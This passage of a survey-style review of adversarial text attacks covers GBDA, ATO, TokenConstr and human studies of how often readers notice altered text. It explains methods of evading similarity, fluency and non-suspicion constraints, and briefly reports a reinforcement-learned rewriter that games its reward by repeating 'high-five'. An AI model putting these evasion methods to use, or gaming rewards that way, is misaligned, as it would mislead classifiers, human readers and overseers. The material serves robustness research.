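|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 314 | 287 | 431 |
| MultiNLI | 290 | 196 | 320 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 471 | 240 | 402 |
| QNLI (question and answer pairs) | 1,473 | 324 | 400 |
| AG News | 457 | 519 | 487 |

BAE's texts were more predictable on four of the five datasets. A few extreme texts can inflate an average perplexity, which may explain the figure for QNLI. Even so, the penalty did no better overall than choosing plausible substitutes from the start, possibly because it used a small language model trained only on Wikipedia, and the search may have found texts that this model penalized too little.

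People noticed GBDA's changes about as often as BAE's. Crowd workers saw an original and an altered Yelp review and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They were right 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for BAE, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Changes that the similarity term lets through

Guo and colleagues write that their attack preserves most of the original meaning, but in some of their examples it doesn't. In one MultiNLI pair, GBDA replaced "no" with "varying" in the second sentence, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The model then classified the pair as entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, instead of contradiction. In another pair, "There isn't a fair representation of board members" became "There isn also a fair representation of board members". The new sentence is ungrammatical, and a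 reader could take it as the opposite of the original.

The similarity term helps to explain such swaps because it gives little weight to very common words such as "no". Suppose "no" has a weight of 0.02 and "pesticide" a weight of 0.20, and that replacing either lowers its best match from 1 to 0.5. With λₛᵢₘ = 100, replacing "no" adds 1 to the loss and replacing "pesticide" adds 10, though the exact figures would differ because the other tokens' vectors would also shift. Replacing a word like "no" can therefore reverse a sentence's meaning while adding little to the loss.

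### Attacking the similarity models themselves

These are second-order adversarial examples in Morris's sense, because the error is in the similarity model. One review in his synonym and antonym experiments predicted that a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" but that young science fiction fans would leave in disgust. The synonym attack changed "however" to "still" and "disgust" to "horror", and the result had a similarity of 0.96 to the original under the Universal Sentence Encoder. The antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the similarity was still 0.92. A threshold of 0.94 would accept only the synonym version, but a threshold of 0.90 would accept both.

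Because similarity models score on different scales, Morris compares BERTScore with the encoder by drawing a constraint robustness curve for each. For each threshold, he plots the success rate of the antonym attack on the horizontal axis and that of the synonym attack on the vertical axis. A good constraint lets many synonym texts through before it lets in many antonym texts, so its curve rises steeply at first. Suppose the two attacks have these success rates:

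| Threshold | Antonym attack | Synonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 70% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.1575. The largest possible area is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and dividing the actual area by this maximum gives 0.75. Morris calls this ratio the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, or ACCS. It is 1 if every synonym text passes before any antonym text, 0 if the order is reversed, and 0.5 if both success rates rise in proportion.

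| Dataset (three models each) | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.57–0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| SST-2 | 0.29–0.41 | 0.42–0.51 |
| MR | 0.38–0.45 | 0.38–0.47 |

Morris concludes that the encoder is effective as a constraint and that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual". But the encoder's lead was not always large. For BERT on MR, it scored 0.383 against BERTScore's 0.382. On the two film review datasets, the encoder exceeded 0.5 only once, and Morris notes that neither measure scored especially high. The results better support ranking the encoder above BERTScore than calling it effective.

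In Morris's appendix, however, BERTScore did better than the encoder. He replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in 1,000 SNLI sentences, once with synonyms and once with antonyms, and tested how well each measure separated the two kinds of change. BERTScore scored 0.71 and the encoder 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better for judging changes of one or two words, and the encoder for larger ones. Another possible explanation is that this test didn't involve a search, which can find weak spots even in a measure that sorts ordinary examples well.

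### Whether this undermines GBDA's penalty

Morris used BERTScore as a threshold, whereas GBDA uses it as a penalty. Tuning the penalty's weight, λₛᵢₘ, can correct for an awkward scale, but not for scoring antonym swaps above synonym swaps. The curve measures this order, which affects a penalty as well as a threshold. If an antonym receives a smaller penalty than a synonym, raising λₛᵢₘ increases both penalties, but the antonym's remains smaller.

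GBDA also relies more heavily on its similarity measure than TextFooler does. TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors remove most antonyms before the sentence encoder scores the candidates. GBDA can substitute any token in the vocabulary, and its fluency term cannot keep antonyms out. The similarity term is therefore its only protection against a reversed meaning, and the gradient leads the search towards changes that this term penalizes too little.

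Morris's result is less damaging to GBDA's penalty for two reasons. His antonym attack had to change at least three words, while a successful GBDA text may need only one or two changes, and BERTScore may be the better measure in that range. Morris also did not test GBDA's version of the score, which combines recall, rarity weights and vectors from a different language model. His experiments are therefore a reason to distrust the penalty, while the "no" and "varying" example shows it failing.

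The penalty is still useful because it keeps the search near the original text, as the trade-off between λₛᵢₘ and success shows, but it cannot certify that a particular text has kept its meaning. For that, an attacker could add hard constraints when drawing the texts, an option Guo and colleagues mention but did not use. This would add little work, since Θ can supply as many texts as needed. If one draw in twenty misleads the model and one in ten of those passes the filter, the attack needs 200 draws on average. The filter should use a different similarity model from the penalty, because the search has already had 100 steps to find the first one's weaknesses.

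## Adversarial Translation Optimization: keeping text grammatical through a long search

The attacks described so far look for changes to a text that should leave the correct answer the same but make a model get it wrong. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method for making sentences harder to translate. The best translation systems now get nearly identical scores on standard benchmarks, and harder sentences might tell them apart. The method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), takes a sentence from an existing benchmark and replaces one token after another. The result may mean something entirely different from the original, but it still has to be English.

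Another option is to have a language model write text that is harder to translate. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model revise a text repeatedly while querying the translation system. Kalikman and colleagues preferred gradients because prompting a model gives no measure of how much each token contributes to difficulty or fluency.

### Why an unconstrained search ends in nonsense

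ATO measures difficulty with Sentinel, a model that predicts from a text alone how good its translation will be. Lower scores mean harder texts; "Good morning!" scores 0.46. Sentinel is differentiable, so ATO can estimate how much replacing any token in the text with any other would change the score.

A search that only lowered this score would end in gibberish. The low score would be accurate, since gibberish is hard to translate, but a benchmark of gibberish is useless. Gibberish is also far easier to find than difficult English. The larger of ATO's two starting vocabularies has about 25,000 tokens, so a 15-token sentence has some 380,000 single-token variants, few of which are good English.

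ATO therefore starts from a real sentence instead of random tokens. Every first candidate is one swap away from grammatical text, so the constraints only have to reject harmful swaps. This advantage fades in a long search, because a candidate at step 20 is one swap away from a text from step 19, whose quality depends on how well the constraints filtered the earlier swaps.

### One step of the beam search

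The search begins with the original sentence and then keeps a beam of 50 texts. Each step works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every text in the beam.
2. For each text, shortlist the 200 swaps with the largest gradients, where a swap is a position and a new token. Punctuation is off limits, as is any position that changed in the previous two steps.
3. Draw 64 swaps per text. The position is random, with better odds where the gradient is larger, and the new token comes from the shortlist for that position. Fifty texts give up to 3,200 candidates.
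4. Calculate the actual loss of every candidate.
5. Keep the 50 candidates with the lowest loss, whichever texts they came from.
6. Add 15 others at random, so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies of one text.

According to both the paper's description and the summary published with the code, *ATO* (2026), the search adds the 15 random texts to the 50 best. In the paper's pseudocode, it instead keeps 35 and adds 15, for a total of 50.

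ATO uses the gradient only to build the shortlist. It scores only texts made of actual tokens, whereas GBDA applied its fluency penalty, language model entropy, to soft mixtures of tokens.

According to the pseudocode, the new beam comes only from the changed texts, so a text cannot stay as it is even if every available swap makes it worse. The two-step freeze also stops the search from immediately undoing a bad swap.

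### The three loss terms

The search minimises

L = D + 20F + 50C

where D is the Sentinel score, F a penalty for unacceptable grammar and C a penalty for straying from the rest of the beam.

F comes from an acceptability classifier, a model that judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Kalikman and colleagues trained theirs on CoLA, a collection of sentences from the linguistics literature labeled for acceptability. If the classifier gives a text a probability p of being acceptable, then F = −ln p. A LanguageTool error count has no gradient, so it could not replace the classifier here. The classifier and Sentinel build on the same language model and split text into the same tokens, so ATO can add their gradients.

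With a weight of 20, this penalty is severe. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the loss rises by 20 × (ln 0.99 − ln 0.97) = 0.41. That is more than the first of ATO's two variants lowered the average Sentinel score over its whole search (0.27).

C is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a text's vector and the beam's average vector. It is meant to keep the beam from splitting into unrelated groups. Unlike the similarity constraints in other attacks, it does not tie the text to the original. The average equals the original's vector only at the start, and ATO recalculates it after every step. If all the texts in the beam drift in the same direction, the average drifts with them and the penalty stays small.

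### Restricting the vocabulary or repairing the text

Kalikman and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the text readable. One, ATO-Direct, restricts the vocabulary. They took a list of about half a million English words and kept the 9,865 that the tokenizer treats as single tokens. Only these words can enter the text, and they can replace only other single-token words. This is a hard constraint, since no sequence of swaps can produce a non-word. It also limits the search to fairly common words and leaves most rare words and names in the original unchanged.

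At the end of the search, ATO-Direct uses Qwen 2.5, a large language model, to calculate the perplexity of every candidate from every step. It returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity, regardless of difficulty. This probably favours candidates from early in the search, which still resemble the original text. The output differs from the original by only one to three words.

ATO-TwoPhase gives the search more freedom and repairs the text afterwards. Its first phase uses the same loss but allows any of 25,329 tokens, including fragments of words, at any position. A second beam search then edits the text with the lowest Sentinel score for 40 steps, using about 87,000 tokens from Qwen's vocabulary and optimizing only for perplexity. Unlike a filter at the end of an ordinary attack, which can only accept or reject a text, this phase can change it. Because the second phase doesn't reward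 difficulty, any difficulty in the final text is left over from the first.

Repair also took much longer than the searches for difficulty. Repairing the 350 texts that Kalikman and colleagues released took 95.5 hours on two GPUs, while the searches for both this set and the ATO-Direct set took about 10 hours in total on one GPU.

### From the Iraq Study Group to the market

In one example, the original sentence is "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase soon replaced "presented" with "banad" and ended with "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase turned this into "Some other shopping clerk insulted anna at the supermarket today" and, after more swaps, "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

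The acceptability penalty was active throughout the first phase but failed to keep the sentence English. The rule that every text must change at every step may be part of the reason. The classifier may also have penalized non-words such as "banad" and "frontd" too little, since the unacceptable sentences in CoLA mostly combine real words in wrong ways. The first phase also picks its output by Sentinel score alone, so it can choose a text with a poor acceptability score.

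Kalikman and colleagues present the first and last sentences as an example of text that became harder to translate while remaining fluent. The last sentence is grammatical, but its perplexity is 70.11, up from 19.77 for the original. Their estimate of translation difficulty rose from 53% to 71%, although nothing in the sentence seems hard to translate.

### Results

The automatic evaluation used 200 sentences and fragments, mostly of 10 to 20 words. Three systems translated each version into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. The model xCOMET then rated the translations from 0 to 1 without a reference translation. For comparison, Kalikman and colleagues had a paraphrasing model reword the originals. They also included a "zero-shot" condition, in which they asked Qwen to replace exactly two words to make the text harder to translate.

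Thirteen people rated versions of 25 other texts for grammar, plausibility as online content, and the quality of their translations by NLLB, the weakest of the three systems.

| Version | Perplexity | Sentinel | xCOMET | Grammar (1–5) | Plausibility (1–5) | Translation, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 62.4 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
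| Zero-shot | 119.4 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase lowered xCOMET the most, but its texts averaged 2.4 in the human ratings. On the raters' scale, 2 means major problems that disrupt the sentence and 3 means noticeable errors that don't seriously affect comprehension, so the abstract's description of the texts as "reasonably grammatical" is generous.

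ATO-TwoPhase's average perplexity is slightly below that of the originals, yet people rated its grammar 1.6 points lower. After forty steps of lowering perplexity, a low score no longer indicates good English. The originals' average is also a poor baseline. Its 95% confidence interval is ±42.6, so a few odd fragments probably inflate it. The Iraq sentence had a perplexity of less than a third of the average.

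People's ratings of the translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. This is only weak evidence of greater difficulty, although the two comparison methods didn't lower the ratings at all.

### Constraints at every step against repair

Human raters scored ATO-Direct higher than ATO-TwoPhase, by 0.5 points on grammar and 0.2 on plausibility, although ATO-TwoPhase had better perplexity. They rated the two methods' translations almost equally. The human ratings favour constraining every step over repairing the text afterwards, and Kalikman and colleagues also recommend ATO-Direct where natural-sounding text matters.

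The evidence is thin, however. The confidence intervals overlap slightly for grammar and considerably for plausibility. The raters also used the grammar scale differently from one another. Their agreement was only 0.18, or 0.41 after correcting for how strict each rater was, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Both variants apply the acceptability penalty at every step, so neither relies on repair alone. ATO-Direct also has a smaller vocabulary, fewer positions to edit and far fewer changed words, and any of these could explain its better grammar. A fairer test would run the whole-word search with and without a repair phase and compare texts that are equally hard to translate.

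### Difficult sentences and broken ones

Replacing two words at random with common English words lowered xCOMET more than ATO-TwoPhase did in all 25 combinations of language and translation system in the paper's appendix. Averaged over the three systems used in the main results, xCOMET was about 0.75 for the randomly altered texts and 0.82 for ATO-TwoPhase. The randomly altered texts were also harder according to MetricX, a second automatic measure, in 21 of the 25 combinations.

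A low score is therefore easy to get, so the case for ATO depends on its texts being better English than random ones. They probably are, but nobody rated the random texts for grammar or plausibility.

Some of the published translation errors have the same problem. ATO-TwoPhase produced the claim that "these methods will not mince to people who already have Type 1 diabetes", which NLLB translated into German as a statement that the methods are not helpful to them. Kalikman and colleagues count this as a mistranslation, but "mince to people" is meaningless, so it has no correct translation, and a human translator might well make the same guess. In another case, NLLB's Spanish translation left out the whole altered sentence "His girlfriend outside of the video footage laughed as she took the video." This is a real failure, because the sentence is odd but understandable and NLLB had translated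 the original correctly.

A harder benchmark should also separate good systems from each other. The appendix covers four strong systems besides NLLB. Averaged over the five languages, their xCOMET scores lie within 0.004 of each other on the originals, within 0.01 on the texts with random common words, and within 0.02 on the ATO-TwoPhase texts. ATO may therefore separate the systems better than random replacement does, but the individual scores have margins of up to 0.03, which is larger than any of these gaps.

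### A rewriter trained on the same kind of constraints

Lowering a text's Sentinel score does not always make it harder to translate. ATO-Direct's texts have a far lower Sentinel score than the zero-shot texts, 0.02 against 0.18, but both have an xCOMET of 0.86. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, found a similar mismatch with another version of Sentinel. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite texts. The model writes several versions of a text, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. When Sentinel supplied the reward for difficulty, the Sentinel score fell as intended, but COMET, a relative of xCOMET, rose from 0.63 to 0.66, which means the translations became slightly better. When the reward came from COMET scores of actual translations by two systems, COMET fell to 0.48.

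The reward also includes an acceptability classifier, a LanguageTool error count, a preference for similar length and a test of similarity to the original. The similarity test is a cosine threshold of 0.70. An earlier version gave higher rewards for greater similarity, so the model learned to copy its input almost unchanged.

In a human evaluation on a scale of 1 to 100, the rewrites lowered translation quality from 56.5 to 41.3, grammaticality from 69.8 to 67.1 and naturalness from 67.1 to 60.0. By contrast, ATO greatly reduced grammaticality but only slightly reduced translation quality. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts, scales and raters, but it suggests that a model that writes whole sentences can stay grammatical more easily than a search that swaps tokens.

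All these constraints are soft, and the model got past them after enough training. One original text reads "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" After 2,000 training steps, the model produced a version in which Guinness "gets its mojo whacked". After 3,000, it produced only the word "high-five", seven times. The average COMET score for this text had fallen by 0.305, which gives a reward of 1.5. Failing the similarity test lowers the reward by 0.8, so the model could fail it and still gain reward overall. To avoid this, Zogaj and colleagues manually chose the model from step 2,000, before the repetition began.

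### When the meaning has to stay the same

No part of ATO preserves the original meaning, and its purpose doesn't require it, because the new sentence is a new test item with its own correct translation. A sentence about an old man at a market is as useful in a translation benchmark as one about the Iraq Study Group. But the new sentence has to mean something definite, which "mince to people" does not, and someone has to judge its translation without the benchmark's reference translation, which is for the original sentence.

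If the aim is to show that a translator fails on a harmless change, the meaning matters again. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, count an attack on a translator as successful only if it damages the meaning of the output more than that of the input. Let x be the original text, x′ the altered text, y the reference translation, and M(x) and M(x′) the translator's outputs. With a similarity score s between 0 and 1, the relative damage to the output is

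d = [s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x′))] / s(y, M(x))

or zero if the new output is at least as close to the reference as the old one. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

Since 1 − s(x, x′) is the damage to the input, this is the same as requiring d to be larger than that damage.

Suppose the similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so d = 0.5. If the altered input has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the sum is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. At a similarity of 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the attack fails, because the input changed more than the output did. A perfectly faithful translator would score about 1, since its output would change as much as its input. The market sentence would therefore probably score near 1 even if its translation were flawless, so this criterion cannot measure what ATO is for.

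Michel and colleagues used chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, as the similarity measure s. Its correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, higher than that of two other translation measures.

In one example, swapping or repeating letters in three words of a French sentence about lawsuits reduced the English translation to "de plus." The input similarity was 0.81 and d was 0.84, for a total of 1.65. But the formula can misjudge an attack when its similarity score is unreliable. In another example, the attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation went from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." Any French reader would understand the altered text, yet the translation omitted the month. The input similarity was only 0.54, because two typos are a lot in a short sentence. The reference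 translation begins with "This is", so the broken output matched it at least as well as the good one, and d was zero.

Michel and colleagues compared three versions of a gradient attack that replaces three words. The averages below are for an older type of French-to-English neural translator.

| Permitted replacements | Input similarity | Output damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
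| One of the 10 nearest words in the model's vectors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped or repeated | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the output most, but it damaged the input just as much. Only the version with swapped letters averaged above 1, and it did so for every language and model tested. Part of its advantage comes from chrF, which measures character overlap, because a misspelled word shares most of its characters with the original and a synonym shares few.

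The difference also mattered in training. When Michel and colleagues trained the translator only on texts from the unconstrained attack, paired with the original reference translations, its chrF score on ordinary French sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4 out of 100. Many of those references were no longer correct translations of the altered inputs. Training on misspelled texts left the score almost unchanged at 55.6 and cut the damage done by letter-swap attacks from 23.6% to 15.7%.

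## TokenConstr: readability and whether readers notice the change

A word swap can keep a review's meaning and still look so odd that a reader suspects a program tampered with it. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) identified three kinds of odd swap that TextFooler makes and wrote a constraint against each. They call the result TokenConstr.

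The experiment used customer reviews from Trustpilot. The target model was a BERT classifier that predicts whether the reviewer is a man or a woman. Misleading such a classifier has a legitimate use, because a reviewer may want to hide their identity and still have people read the review. TextFooler succeeded on 3,426 of the 4,095 reviews that the model had classified correctly.

### What a readability formula measures

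Tonni and colleagues scored 1,800 of the altered reviews and their originals with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which Rudolf Flesch developed in the 1940s to make newspapers easier to read:

FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The paper gives the constant as 206.85, but its example scores match 206.835. Higher scores mean easier text. Scores in the 60s indicate plain English, and scores below 30 indicate text best suited to university graduates.

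The sentence "The two leads have great chemistry and the jokes are never flat" has 12 words and 15 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 12.18 − 105.75 = 88.9. Replacing "great" with "gargantuan" adds three syllables and lowers the score by 84.6 × 3/12 = 21.15 points, to 67.8. In a 64-word review, the average length in this dataset, the same swap would lower the score by only 4 points.

When an attack replaces one word with one word, the numbers of words and sentences stay the same, so only the syllable count can change the score. TextFooler lowered the mean score by 4.15 points, from 50.91 to 46.76, which is equivalent to about one extra syllable for every 20 words. The score fell for 56% of the reviews, and the rest stayed the same or became easier to read according to the formula.

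Two of the altered reviews show how poorly readability scores measure quality. In one, "very cheap" became "exceedingly affordable" and "very quick" became "extraordinarily speedy". Its score fell from 63.70 to 5.53, although a reader can still follow it. In the other, "what more can i say will use again" became "what more can i explaining yearning used again". This is nonsense, but it scored 59.68, 54 points "easier" than the first. The person who compared each review with its original gave the first a middling rating and the second the worst possible one.

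The formula doesn't measure grammar, meaning or word order, so shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change its score. Swapping in a short word that doesn't belong can even raise the score. TextFooler changed "dac cables" (a kind of network cable) to "dac yarn", which scores higher because "yarn" has one fewer syllable than "cables".

### Three kinds of odd swap

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each original next to its altered version, with the changed words in colour, and rated the pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Tonni and colleagues call this measure adversarial closeness. Three workers rated each of 300 pairs, and one worker rated each of the other 1,500. The table shows how often each kind of odd swap occurred and the average rating of the reviews that contained it.

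| Kind of swap | Example | Reviews | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name | "the us and china" → "the us and porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 |
| Inconsistent word form | "technical salesperson" → "technician salesperson" | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | "bill" → "lois" (French for "laws") | 22 | 2.78 |
| All reviews | | 1,800 | 2.82 |

In a regression on all three kinds, a changed name worsened the rating by about 0.32 points, while the other two had no measurable effect. Together, the three kinds explained about half a percent of the variation in ratings. The test could hardly have detected an effect of foreign words, since only 22 reviews contained one. But the 598 reviews with inconsistent word forms got almost the same ratings as the rest.

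Tonni and colleagues still wrote constraints for all three, partly because the readability scores of these reviews had fallen slightly more than average. This drop is a weak reason for adding constraints, given what the readability formula measures.

### How the constraints reject candidates

TokenConstr keeps TextFooler's search and filters. A candidate must also pass three new tests before the target model scores it.

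The first test rejects any candidate that changes the name of a person, organisation or place. One program corrects the spelling and another restores capital letters, because names are hard to recognise in lower-case text. The language-processing library spaCy then tags the names. The test therefore rejects "porcelain" for "china", so the search instead replaced "cables" with "telegrams" and "i" with "u" elsewhere in the review, and the rating improved from 5 to 3. The test protects a name even if spaCy gets its type wrong, as it did when it labelled Alamo, a car hire company, as a person.

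For the second test, a program lists every form of the original word and the part-of-speech tags those forms can have. The replacement passes if its own tag is on the list. "Technical" can only be an adjective, so the noun "technician" fails. But "service" can be a noun or a verb, so the list includes the tag for "-ing" forms, and "servicing" passes. TokenConstr also adds such forms to the candidates. In the paper's example, "excellent service" becomes "marvelous servicing" and "had tyre fitted" becomes "had wheeled adjusting". A replacement can pass because its tag would suit the original word in another sentence, even if it doesn't fit this one. Requiring the replacement to have the same tag as the original word would be stricter.

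The third test runs a language detector on each changed word and rejects the candidate if English is not among the possible languages. "Lois" should fail this test, but a single word gives the detector little evidence. One of the finished reviews contains the phrase "technical marchand", which uses the French word for "merchant".

### Rating the worst texts again

Tonni and colleagues applied TokenConstr to the 449 reviews whose TextFooler versions were rated 4 or 5, then collected ratings of the new versions. The new version was rated better than the old one for 247 reviews (55%). These were 191 of the 364 reviews rated 4 and 56 of the 85 rated 5.

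The sizes of these improvements are less certain. According to the paper, 103 reviews went from a 4 to a 1, but in its final distribution the number of reviews rated 1 rose only from 176 to 196, so most of the 103 must have improved by less. A move from 4 to 3 would fit the distribution much better. The total of 247 is the same either way.

Some of these improvements would probably have occurred even if the constraints had no effect. Most of the original ratings came from a single worker, and the workers often disagreed. All three workers agreed on only 7% of the 300 pairs with three ratings, and the paper's figures imply that any two of them gave the same rating in at most 38% of cases. Some reviews therefore had a 4 or 5 only because they happened to get a strict rater, and a second rater would tend to give them a better score. Having new workers rate the same TextFooler texts would have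 shown the size of this effect, but the paper reports no such comparison.

The average for all 1,800 reviews is also biased. Tonni and colleagues report that it improved from 2.82 to 2.54, although the distribution they print gives 2.59. They used the TokenConstr version of a review where it had the better rating and kept the TextFooler version otherwise, so the average could improve but never get worse. For example, if two reviews are both rated 4 and their new versions are rated 3 and 5, the new versions are no better on average, but keeping the better rating of each pair lowers the average to 3.5.

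The study also leaves out reviews already rated 1 to 3, so it cannot show whether the constraints would make a decent text worse. The paper doesn't report how often the search still misled the classifier with the extra constraints. A fairer test would apply both attacks to a random sample of reviews and have new raters judge both versions without knowing which attack produced each.

Readability scores had no clear relation to the improvement in ratings. Among the 247 improved reviews, 135 of the TextFooler versions were harder to read than the originals, by an average of 9.18 Flesch points. With TokenConstr, 116 were still harder, by 8.57 points. Limiting the drop in the Flesch score would therefore be a poor substitute for the three constraints, since it would reject suitable replacements for being long and allow short ones that make no sense.

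These ratings also don't measure non-suspicion directly, because the workers could see the original, while an actual reader of a review sees only the altered text. Tonni and colleagues compared closeness ratings of TextFooler's film reviews with ratings of how suspicious the same texts looked on their own, and found a correlation of 0.58. Workers rated 34% of the texts as clearly different from the original, but only 21% as probably or certainly the work of a computer.

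### How often readers notice

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of what readers notice. It used nine word-based attacks against sentiment classifiers on three review datasets (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp), and 378 people judged the results. Each person first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

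The participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. With equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of about 69%, almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler alone. The participants also marked the words they thought had changed, and found 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. In a second task, the researchers told them how many words had changed, and they found 52%.

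| Attack | Judged computer-altered | Given the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| IGA | 59.1% | 87.5% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| Original texts | 21.4% | 88.8% |

BAE and CLARE, both based on masked language models, raised less suspicion than most of the other attacks. But low suspicion doesn't make a text valid. People gave the original label to texts from these two attacks only 55.4% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

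Unclear meaning was the strongest sign of tampering. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". They also became more suspicious as more words were changed. Detection did not consistently improve with fluency in English. People with professional-level English detected 64.6% of the altered texts, while native speakers and people with limited English each detected fewer than 58%.

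Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammatical errors don't make readers suspicious, but their data may show the opposite. Participants were asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?" They suspected 44.6% of the texts with a recorded answer of "yes" and 73.0% of those with a recorded answer of "no". Dyrmishi and colleagues take "yes" to mean that the text contains errors. If it instead means that the text respects grammar rules, participants were more suspicious of the ungrammatical texts.

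Other figures in the paper also suggest that the answers are the wrong way round. When people saw only the altered text, CLARE had the highest reported rate of grammatical errors (53.8%) and BERT-Attack the lowest (23.7%). But when people also saw the original and said whether the attack had added errors, CLARE had the lowest rate (16.4%) and BERT-Attack the highest (55.4%). Reversing the first set of answers would remove the contradiction. Dyrmishi repeats the original conclusion in *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later summary for general readers, so the finding may have spread further than it should have.

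The 60.33% rate may be too high for the texts these attacks usually produce. The researchers chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts may have made up a larger share than usual. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words, which may partly explain FGA's low rate. The participants also knew that a program had altered some of the texts, whereas people reading reviews online have no particular reason to look for such changes.

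### Degrees of suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) measures degrees of suspicion, because a typing error may make a reader only slightly suspicious while a meaningless phrase may leave no doubt. It reports 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Some sentences were originals, and the others came from four attacks, including one that introduces typing errors.

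| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

The ratings for the genetic attack and TextFooler did not differ significantly from those for the originals, though both differences came close to significance. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, workers suspected 27% of all altered sentences. Tonni and colleagues consider this figure "ridiculously low" and point out that counting every rating above 1 gives 71%, which is nearer to the 60% in the earlier study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But by that definition, workers also suspected 61% of the original sentences. Under either definition, the gap between altered and original sentences is 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier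 study.

The two studies also disagree about which attacks raise more suspicion. BAE raised less than TextFooler in the first study and more in the second. Tonni and colleagues don't know why, but it may be because Dyrmishi and colleagues controlled how many words had changed, while Tonni and colleagues used whatever the attacks produced. Until someone resolves the difference, neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing an attack.

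Readers' expectations affect their ratings too. Four in five sentences in this study were altered, but the workers didn't know that. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told workers that altered sentences outnumbered originals. This made the workers more suspicious of both kinds of sentence but didn't help them tell the two apart. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals.

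An attack can't consult human raters at every step, so a non-suspicion constraint needs an automatic score. Existing measures of overlap and similarity are inadequate for this. Tonni and colleagues tested eleven, including BLEU and BERTScore, and none correlated with the suspicion ratings more strongly than 0.14 in either direction.

They therefore trained a predictor on the ratings. It averages the outputs of a BERT model that takes the sentence as input and a second model that uses 322 numerical features, such as the share of changed words, the number of grammatical errors and a suspicion rating from GPT-4. On 315 test sentences, its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with human ratings, so the predictor accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. The correlation was 0.37 for TextFooler's sentences alone and 0.15 for BAE's.

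Tonni and colleagues then added the predictor to TextFooler as a hard constraint, with a limit of 2.5 on predicted suspicion. They selected 23 sentences for which TextFooler's version exceeded this limit and the constrained attack found an acceptable alternative. Five workers compared the two versions of each sentence and chose the one that looked more like human writing. Most workers preferred the constrained version in 18 of 23 cases (p = 0.011). In separate ratings, the average suspicion was 2.26 for the constrained versions and 2.61 for TextFooler's.

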